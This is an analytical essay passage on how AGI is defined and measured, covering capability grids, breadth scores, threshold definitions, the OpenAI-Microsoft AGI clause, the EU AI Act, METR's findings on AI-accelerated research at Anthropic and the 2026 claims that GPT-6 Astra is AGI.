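| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
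| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so an examiner would compare its written English with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Percentiles also make scores on different tasks easier to combine, because a mark of 60 may mean quite different things in arithmetic and poetry, whereas the 60th percentile at least has the same definition in both.

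To reach a level in the general column, a system must meet that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the same level. They agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, but they think it must come with reliable performance, and that a model that can write code but isn't reliably correct is not yet general enough.

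The grid is only a framework for a test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They also want testers to keep adding tasks until the only failures anyone can find are too specialised to matter. Without answers to these questions, two examiners could use the same grid and put a jagged system at different levels. For example, system A's level depends on its three scores of 95 if "most" means more than half, but on its two scores of 10 if "most" means 90%.

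The grid has five levels of AI performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They want to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects and decide how to regulate it, since a failure in a specialised system is less likely to spread across many sectors. They propose five levels, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task:

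| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human cognition | – |
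| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | – |

This scale separates a self-driving car from a Go program, while the DeepMind grid puts both in the same column. But it is still coarse in the range that most arguments about AGI concern. It gives the same rating, G.3, to ChatGPT-3.5, which could only hold a conversation, and to the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated, which could also operate a web browser and use other software.

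The ratings also depend on how domains are divided. Waymo's car is rated G.2 because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as a single domain. Driving involves interpreting sensor data, planning a route, and balancing safety against speed and comfort. Someone who counted these as separate domains could argue for G.3. The examiner who split writing into letters, reports and stories similarly divided one domain into several.

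### Ten domains from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take their list of domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognitive ability into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists arrived at these divisions largely by giving people many different tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities for AI and weighted each at 10% to prioritise breadth. A system scores 100% if it matches a well-educated adult in all ten. Their definition therefore sets a threshold for AGI, but scores below it measure the breadth of a system's abilities.

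They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge from memory | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
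| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores are very uneven across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but none for storing long-term memories. The memory tests cover things most people do without effort, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or the plot of a film they saw last weekend. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding false statements, an ability counted under retrieving knowledge.

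Each domain has a maximum of 10 points, so a system can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at something else. A model that won every mathematics competition would score no more for mathematics than one that met the standard of a well-educated adult. The cap makes the total a better measure of breadth than an uncapped average.

The total still depends on the weights. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, or 90%, but only 21 of the 60 points in the other six domains, or 35%. Doubling the weight of the first four domains would raise its total from 57% to 66%. Weights must also be chosen within each domain. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, as much as GPT-5 earned for all of its visual abilities, while planning a sequence of actions is worth 1.

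Using human psychology to choose the domains makes the list less arbitrary, but the list may not suit machines. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities describe how people differ from one another, and a model's strengths and weaknesses may not fall into the same categories. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check tests designed for people before using them on computers, because a test that measures one ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave physical skills and specialised professional knowledge out of their score, and they say it does not directly predict how many jobs AI could automate.

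The 57% score is for a 2025 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model could score very differently, especially if it has a working long-term memory, since that domain is worth 10 points.

### Average performance on the tasks that come up

A list of human abilities is one way to choose tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest using the tasks that a system will actually meet. They argue that people who test AI for "intelligence" tend to make three assumptions: that a system should be able to do many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They think only the first is needed. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

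E_G(M) = 𝔼[f_M(t)], with each task t drawn from the distribution Q

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability that each task comes up. The symbol 𝔼 means expected value, so the formula is an average that gives common tasks more weight than rare ones.

This deals with the splitting problem, as long as Q comes from outside the test. If writing makes up 20% of what people ask a system to do, letters, reports and stories together still make up 20%, and A's mean stays at 61 however finely the examiner divides them. But people need different things, so a hospital and a software company would have different distributions and could rank A and B in opposite orders without either being wrong.

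Dhar and colleagues argue for testing on many tasks by extending results from the theory of multitask learning, in which a system learns several tasks together. They conclude that testing on n tasks shrinks the margin of error in predicting performance on further tasks by a factor of roughly √n, so 100 tasks would give a margin about a tenth as wide as one task would. The guarantee applies only to new tasks from the same distribution, so it wouldn't cover a hospital's tasks if the test tasks came from a software company.

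They also accept that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. To capture this, they add a measure of spread, which they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But they use a different formula, based on how far the difficulties of the solved problems lie from their average, which has two faults. It gives the same spread, about 3.2, to a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and a system that solves only problems between 5 and 10, although the second fails every easy problem. And if the first system improves until it solves everything up to 10, its spread rises to 9.1 and it counts as less general. The original formula has neither fault, so it is the better choice.

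### What can be proved about the choice of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, learning quickly, applying past experience to new tasks and staying within set constraints. To meet the breadth condition, a system must reach a pass mark on a specified share of tasks, such as 95%, with each task weighted by its probability. All nine conditions are relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a scoring method and a limit on resources such as computing time. Majumdar also proves several results about how far any claim of AGI depends on the distribution of tasks.

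Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can meet the definition under one distribution of tasks and fail it under another. The proof puts all of the probability on a task the system does well, and then on a task it does badly. No one would call a system AGI after testing it on a single task, but the worked example shows that much milder changes in the tasks' weights can also reverse the verdict.

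One way to avoid choosing weights is to use the average score that a system is guaranteed to reach under any weights. Majumdar shows that for any finite list of tasks, this guaranteed average equals the system's score on its worst task. It would be 10 for A and 60 for B, which fits the impression that B is broader. But on a long list of tasks, every real system, and every person, would get nearly the same score, because each scores close to zero on something.

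Majumdar claims too much for another theorem, which is supposed to show that if a system fails any task, an "arbitrarily small" shift in the distribution can make it fail the breadth condition. The proof moves probability onto the failed task, and it has to move enough to push the total share of failures above what the condition allows. Suppose the condition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system currently fails on 1%. Then no shift of less than four percentage points can make it fail the condition. A small shift is enough only when the system is already close to the limit.

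The theorems establish that a statement such as "this system is 57% of the way to AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and their weights. Breadth can still be measured, however. A price index also depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, but it is informative about inflation if they keep the basket the same or explain any changes.

Some systems rank in the same order however the domains are weighted. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in each of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so changing the weights can change the size of the gap but can't put GPT-4 ahead. Rankings of successive models from one developer may often be this stable, but the ranking of a jagged AI system against a person will depend on the weights.

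### Can developers buy breadth?

Chollet points out that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at any task they know about. This is a problem for measures of breadth even when everyone agrees on the tasks and weights, because developers with enough training data can add breadth one task at a time.

Suppose a third system, C, matches B's score of 60 on all five tasks. B's developers gave it 100,000 practice examples for each task, and C's developers gave it ten. Measures based only on scores would rate B and C equally general. Chollet would rate C as far more intelligent, because it got the same skill from much less experience, and he would expect it to do better on a sixth task that neither team had prepared for. To measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, he considers what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the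 old ones. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this efficiency using only the sort of basic knowledge he thinks people are born with.

One of Majumdar's theorems makes the worry more exact by limiting the gap between a system's average score on n tasks it has practised and its average over the whole distribution of tasks. The expected gap is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about the practice tasks the system has absorbed. If n is 200, the limit is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when I is 1, and 0.4 when I is 16. So the more a system's training has been fitted to the tasks in a test, the weaker the guarantee that it will perform similarly on other tasks.

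Dhar and colleagues reply that tests in Chollet's style fail to predict the kinds of performance people care about. They compared language models' scores on two versions of ARC with their rankings on LMArena, where people choose between the answers of competing models, and with their results in programming, answering questions and extracting information from text. Models that did better on ARC did not consistently do better on the other measures. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it is weaker as a reply to Chollet, because he wanted to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, and most of what people ask a chatbot to do is familiar.

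A better reply to Chollet is to count learning as one of the tasks. Morris and colleagues do this by including the ability to learn new skills in generality. They reason that developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use, so a system that couldn't learn would eventually meet ordinary tasks it couldn't do. On this view, Chollet has identified an important kind of task, and a system that can't do it is less broad. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise say that their metric could apply to learning, with difficulty depending on how much practice and guidance the system gets, though they tested only skills that their subjects already had.

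Someone who holds the breadth definition can accept this reply and keep the definition, but the reply works only if learning counts for enough of the score. In the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used, working out an unstated rule from feedback is worth 1 point in 100. GPT-5 didn't get that point, which barely lowered its total.

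## How do threshold definitions differ, and what is the line for?

A threshold definition sets the score that a system must reach on a measure of breadth to count as AGI. The best-known definitions put this line in very different places because they differ on which tasks count, which people the system is compared with, and how many tasks it must pass. People usually draw the line to mark the point at which AI starts to have different consequences, so a good line is one where the consequences do change. Contracts and laws also need a line so that the people bound by them know when a right ends or whom a rule covers.

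### Where the main definitions put the line

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the "employment test" as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, including physical ones, to an acceptable standard. Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do, so his test provides a scale as well as a threshold.

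OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, finds the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. The charter is stricter than Nilsson's test because systems must outperform people, but looser because "most" of the work is enough. "Highly autonomous" also rules out a system that only answers questions. The charter doesn't specify how to count the work. Some occupations employ millions of people and others a few hundred, so a system might be able to replace half of all workers but only a small share of occupations, or the reverse.

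In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) keep the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" but require only performance at or above human level. They leave out autonomy because they want a definition based on measurable performance.

Other definitions count cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them. Todd cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things they do. The AI Futures group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sets a much higher standard with its "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which must at least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

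Todd thinks AI systems should be compared with skilled people, since employers don't hire at random. A reader of his post objects that skill depends on equipment, because an expert with pencil and paper is far better at mathematics than one without, and better still with mathematical software. A complete definition would therefore have to specify which tools the human experts may use and how much time they get.

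Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoids these choices with his term "transformative AI". It means AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

| Definition | Which tasks | Which people are the standard | How much a system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Paid jobs, including physical ones | People who ordinarily do the job | All, with the fraction measuring progress |
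| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Most |
| Hinton | Cognitive tasks | "Humans", unspecified | Nearly all |
| TED-AI | Cognitive tasks | The top experts | Virtually all |
| Transformative AI | Any | None | Enough to cause change like the industrial revolution |

A system could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. A TED-AI without a robot body could not do a roofer's job, so it would fail the employment test. A system that was brilliant at scientific research but poor at most other jobs could be transformative, as Todd notes, while falling far short of the charter's threshold.

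Todd also points out a drawback of defining AI by its effects, which is that the definition can't be used to predict which systems will have them. An observer might not be sure that a system qualified until the economy had changed. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that people often conflate: technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. A system may reach the capability target years before the other two, because companies have to adopt it and regulators may have to allow it.

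### Economically valuable work changes

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Togelius (2025) describes a separate problem with definitions based on paid work. He begins with the best version he can think of. The system would do a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks that don't involve handling physical things. It would need no more than a short prompt or a single example, and it would compete with an average professional on quality, speed and cost.

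He then argues that even this version is "irredeemably broken", because technology changes which tasks are economically important. Monks copied manuscripts until the printing press arrived, typesetters lost their trade to desktop publishing, and nobody now makes a living by checking spelling. People who lose one kind of work find another. Togelius says that, taken literally, the definition means we have already reached AGI several times.

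That last claim goes too far. Different inventions took over copying, typesetting and spelling, centuries apart, whereas his definition requires one system that does nearly everything with little instruction. But the changing list is still a problem. Suppose people are paid for 100 tasks and a new system can do 90 of them. Businesses adopt it, and the people it displaces move to 90 new tasks, of which the system can do 30. It can now do only 30 of the 100 tasks people are paid for, so it was AGI when it launched but no longer is, even though it has lost no ability.

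One fix is to freeze the list of tasks, so that AGI means a system that can do 90% of the tasks that were economically valuable in January 2025. Togelius accepts that this defines something, but objects that AGI would mean something else the next year. That would happen only if people kept updating the list. With a fixed date, a forecast about the list could turn out right or wrong like any other. The list would slowly become less relevant, since a machine that could do most of the paid work of 1800 would mainly do farm work, but over ten years the loss would probably be tolerable.

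Another way to fix the definition is to require the system to also do every task that becomes valuable later. Togelius rightly replies that nobody could test this without waiting decades, but this version comes closer to what worries people about their jobs. Workers displaced from the old tasks are safe as long as they can learn the new ones sooner or more cheaply than machines can, which a fixed list of tasks can't show.

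### Why human level?

Todd draws the line at the human level for a practical reason. AI that can do less than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive, but AI that can do almost everything a person can do could work independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy.

Electricity, computers and the internet left economic growth steady at about 2% a year. Todd expects a machine that could do almost any human job to have a much larger effect, because it could also do science and AI research. He thinks this could produce 100 years of scientific progress in ten.

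A smooth rise in ability can have sudden consequences because of bottlenecks. Suppose a job consists of many tasks that each take a person the same time. AI does a share s of them instantly and at no cost, and a person does the rest. One person can then turn out 1/(1 − s) times as much as before:

| Share of the job that AI does | Output per person |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
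| 99% | 100 |
| All of it | No person needed |

Automating the first 50% of a person's work adds as much output as one extra worker, while going from 90% to 99% adds as much as 90 workers. At 100%, output depends only on how many machines there are. The jump comes from the person's remaining share shrinking to nothing, so the AI need not change in kind along the way. Real gains would be smaller, because AI takes time and money to run, people have to check its work, and customers may not want 100 times as much of the product.

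Work can also change a great deal well before a system reaches the line. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* cites the word processor, which transformed secretarial work without doing everything that a secretary did in the 1960s. That fits the table, since doubling output per person is reason enough to reorganise an office. Todd's line is meant to mark a later point, at which no person has to run the office.

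Feedback can also make consequences change suddenly. If AI helps to improve AI, each gain leads to another. If each new gain is r times as large as the last, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + r + r² + …, which comes to 2 if r is 0.5 and to 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. A small increase in r, from 0.9 to 1.1, would therefore turn a large but limited improvement into a runaway one.

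### The speed-up at Anthropic

Since November 2026, readers have been able to compare this reasoning with evidence from inside a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing.

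METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The published evidence is mainly an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models are.

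METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change, though it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

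Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms provided between half and two thirds of the earlier progress, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
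2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

She calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. In the idealised table above, a tenfold gain corresponds to AI doing 90% of the job.

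Models remained very uneven during this faster period. Todd's post, written several months into it, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, listed things that AI still did worse than almost anyone, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, navigating simple websites and running a vending machine when customers try to cheat it. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. But AI systems sped up AI research without first becoming good at everything else, and one of the main effects Todd expects from human-level AI began well before AI reached that level in general.

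Someone who favours the human-level line could reply that the largest effects are still to come, since people still direct the research at Anthropic and the biggest jump in the table comes at the end. This may well be right, but the jump would come at the end of automating AI research, which has little to do with how well the same system handles decorators. For this consequence, at least, a threshold for one ability is more useful than a threshold for all of them.

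### Lines for particular abilities

Todd accepts much of this. He recommends saying which ability one means, and his own list includes automating coding, AI research, most remote work and science in general. He suggests testing whether AI research has been automated by asking if progress would slow more if a company stopped using its AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. AI Futures likewise defines two narrower milestones that come before TED-AI: an "Automated Coder" that could replace an AI project's entire software staff, and a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that could do all of its research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

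Anthropic's safety policy includes a line of this kind. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the line. On November 10, 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had crossed it, based on its expectations for future models.

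Even a line this narrow is hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Expert forecasts were no better a guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that anyone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the underlying pace had hardly changed. Better data could settle this dispute because it is about a rate of progress, but would not settle a dispute about what "general" means.

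The most important line in the feedback argument may come later, at the point where AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. The speed-up at Anthropic convinced him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. It also rules out the view that extra labour would not help at all because there is too little computing power for experiments.

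The shortage could still slow research later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger models than a company can train. So although Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, he is only moderately more confident that a runaway acceleration would follow. The evidence suggests that r in the simple model above has risen, but it doesn't show whether r exceeds 1.

### A contract that depended on AGI

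Researchers can work with several thresholds at once, but a contract needs one that both parties accept. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under what became known as the AGI clause of their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

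A pure breadth definition would have been useless here because it sets no line, and a licence either permits a sale or does not. Payments could perhaps shrink gradually as systems became more general, if both companies agreed on how to measure generality. The charter's definition did set a line, but it gave no way to tell when a system had crossed it. The two companies also had opposite interests in the answer, since OpenAI would regain rights by declaring AGI and Microsoft would lose them.

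They therefore tried something easier to measure. As Willison recounts, the technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement from the previous year tied AGI to profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test has almost nothing to do with generality. A system that only designed drugs could pass it, and one that could do every office job would fail if competition kept prices low. The test also required only the ability to generate these profits, so whether OpenAI had achieved AGI could be disputed before it earned them.

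In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that, under new terms with Microsoft, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The terms also made less of the deal depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would cover systems built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights still depended on AGI. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the announcement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out.

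The clause lasted six more months. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The announcement does not mention the AGI clause, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take the wording to mean it is gone. The companies had previously tried a description of abilities, a sum of money and a panel of experts, but they settled on dates, which do not require a definition of AGI.

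### A law that starts from breadth

The European Union's AI Act has to distinguish between models, so it can't use a date in this way. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by breadth. The European Commission quotes Article 3(63), which defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however its provider markets it, and can be built into other companies' products. The definition contains no human benchmark and does not mention AGI. It resembles the breadth definitions that require a minimum of competence, although the Act attaches legal duties to it. The Act exempts models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

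The words "significant" and "wide" leave a company unsure whether the rules cover its model, so in 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a numerical threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but it can test a model's breadth only once the model exists, and two examiners might disagree about the result.

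The compute threshold is only a proxy for breadth, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it, while a model below the threshold may still qualify if it is broad enough. The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22, a tenth of the final figure. Article 3(63) does not favour either figure, so the choice was about how many companies to regulate. When the final guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher figure and another 126 that might be.

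The Act sets a further line at 10^25 operations, 100 times higher. It presumes that models above this line pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them for such risks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. As training becomes more efficient, developers will need fewer operations to build equally general or risky models, so some models that would once have been above a line will fall below it. The Commission can still call a model below the lower line general-purpose because of what it can do, and can designate one below the higher line as a systemic risk on other criteria.

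## Do the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI?

The AI systems of 2026 count as AGI under a breadth definition, as did the models before them, but under most threshold definitions they either fall short or have not yet been shown to qualify. The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and two prominent executives announced, without naming a test, that AGI had arrived.

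### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

He went into more detail in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected AGI to be a moment everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now calls AGI "this blurry thing" that people define for themselves. He thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one will "cross most people's AGI threshold".

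Brockman names no threshold, so it is hard to see what test result would count against his view. He comes closest to a criterion when he asks whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He treats how it does this as a detail, so a model that writes itself notes could qualify, as could one that changes its own internal settings.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. According to the Free Press Journal, the post cited four years of progress in OpenAI's models and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems on which OpenAI trained Astra. Neither is a measure of what Astra can do. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post left out this benchmark. Gil Luria, an analyst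 at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until someone sees it happen.

Shortly before Astra's release, Huang had come closer to defining AGI by breadth. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* quotes him as saying that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks". By that definition, Astra only increased the number of tasks for which AI had achieved AGI.

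Both men also had a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells AI chips and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to consider the evidence separately from their announcements.

### Comparing Astra with the published tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which is linked to the main research conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society pointed out that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also said that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of proposals, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI.

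Astra's scores, most of which OpenAI reported itself, vary a great deal:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many disciplines | 57.2% |
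| AutomationBench | Automating work | 41.4% |

The tests differ too much in difficulty for an average to measure breadth, but the scores show that Astra is competent at several very different kinds of computer work.

The comparison also has large gaps. The AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. A missing result doesn't mean the system failed, but leaving it out can make the system look broader than it is, especially if researchers mostly write tests for things they expect AI to be able to attempt.

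### Whose abilities are they?

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer can check. People could easily have taken the result as further evidence that Astra was AGI, but the AGI Society concluded that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

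Any measure of breadth depends heavily on whether it counts what a single system can do or pools the abilities of many. Deep Blue could play chess and AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, but neither could do both. The combined abilities of all AI systems were broad before those of any single system were. Pooling is reasonable for asking how AI as a whole will affect employment, since an employer can buy five systems, but it gives the wrong answer about whether one of the five is general.

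The boundary of a system isn't always obvious, because a model can call on other programs. A sensible rule would be to credit a system with an ability if a user can give it the task and it finds the right component without help. Under this rule, Astra's breadth includes checking the proof but not producing it, because Astra's users had no access to the internal model.

### What ARC-AGI-3 showed

The most striking evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles that Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system learns. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game works, and plan a route to the goal. People can solve all of the games, but earlier in 2026 the best models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for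 GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. In the other, the software also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. How much reasoning the testers allowed made a large difference in the first setup and almost none in the second:

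| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard score is useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same setup. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people, who take the test with their memories intact. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad would also do worse. The gap between the scores still shows a weakness in Astra, which is much better at playing the games than at deciding what it will need to remember.

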